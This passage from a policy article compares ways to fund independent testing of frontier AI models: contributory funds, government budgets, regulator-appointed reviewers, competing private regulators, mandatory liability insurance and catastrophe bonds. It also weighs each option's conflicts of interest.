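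Competitive bidding also exposes confidential information to more people, because bidders need to know something about an unreleased model before they can plan how to test it. Bidders could instead write plans for the previous version, and only the winner would see the new one. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration body to settle disputes about access, but acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how much protection confidential information needs.

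The plan would cost money before anyone tested a model. Besides the fund, it needs organisations to license IVOs, certify evaluators, check methods and settle disputes, and most of these either don't exist yet or lack the authority to do this work. It also needs a law that goes further than the one in Illinois, which lets developers choose their own auditors.

### Funds that companies join by choice

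A voluntary fund could start much sooner. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the paper cites, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money.

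Koivula and Tlaie cite TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. This shows that companies will sometimes submit to inspection without a law requiring it. But the association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could presumably cost it money. A fund that only pays for assessments lacks that incentive.

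A company that dislikes the findings could also stop contributing, and the most reckless developer might never join. Meta partly addressed the first problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust intended to last six years. The Board's short-term funding is secure, but it still relies on Meta to top up the trust. AI companies could similarly commit funds for several years at a time, which would at least stop them from cutting off an evaluator straight after a bad report.

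### Government money

Government funding replaces developers' money entirely. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. That budget is comparable to the roughly $100 million that two of the biggest spenders would together pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund, so a government can afford testing on that scale. It can also pay for dull work that no company wants, such as repeating old tests.

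But taxpayers would pay to check some of the world's richest companies, and government evaluators depend on politicians. The unpublished report from the US red-teaming exercise illustrates the risk of that dependence. Kalkar and colleagues also worry about budget cuts and limits on public salaries, which make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Freelancers might ease the salary problem, since a specialist who wouldn't take a government job could still work for the government ten days a year.

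A government can also choose the evaluator and make the company pay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. An AI regulator that always appointed the reviewer could draw from a pool without first setting up a national fund. This would suit investigating a particular problem better than routine testing, because someone has to decide that a review is necessary.

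### Private regulators that compete

Supporters of private regulators think governments will never write good technical rules fast enough. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers must buy their services. According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that these regulators would be closer to the technology than a government agency and competition would push them to keep improving their standards.

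*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, compares three US proposals and finds that they separate developers from their testers to different degrees. It criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators with protections for their independence. The paper leaves open whether there should be one verification organisation or several.

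If developers choose their regulator, regulators will compete to please them, and developers may prefer one that finishes quickly and finds little, as banks did with credit rating agencies. Fathom wants the government to authorise and oversee the verifiers, but would make certification voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part. Assigning regulators at random would remove the incentive to please developers, but also much of the competition. The government could restore some competition by giving more assignments to regulators whose findings are confirmed by repeat tests.

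One advantage of having several competing regulators rather than a single fund is that a freelancer dropped by one regulator for a harsh report could work for another.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion and thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would use up the whole amount. It expects to pay out an average of $10 million a year, but if the true chance is 0.5%, the average is $50 million. An evaluator who plays down the danger could therefore cost the insurer $40 million a year, so the insurer has a strong reason to hire an evaluator who reports the danger frankly.

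Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that lower risks let insurers offer cheaper policies and attract more customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, any further safety improvement saves it money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

So far, insurers know too little about AI to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security and could price the risk but do little to reduce it.

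Some insurers may prefer not to inspect their customers' systems. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that an insurer that finds a flaw in a customer's network and does nothing about it could face a claim itself. Customers also hesitate to share internal data in case the insurer uses it against them in a dispute. An evaluator paid by the insurer could have a new conflict, because the insurer wants to know the true risk before an accident but may want evidence afterwards that the developer broke the terms of its policy. A pool should assign different people to assess the risk and to investigate the accident, and neither the insurer nor the developer should choose the investigator.

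Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters. If the accident in the example did $1 trillion of damage, the insurer would pay only the first $10 billion, or 1%, and would have no financial reason to care how far the damage went beyond that. The law would also have to forbid developers from buying the policy from an insurance company they set up themselves, because that would bring back the original problem.

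Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a stake in insurance. The group wanted to see progress towards alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly.

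Investors could take on some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, where investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors regularly, but they can lose their money if a disaster that meets the bond's definition occurs. This could raise more money than insurers would risk on their own, and investors would want an honest assessment before buying. But the developer and the investors would have to agree on a definition of disaster, and investors would probably know even less than insurers about what happens inside the company.
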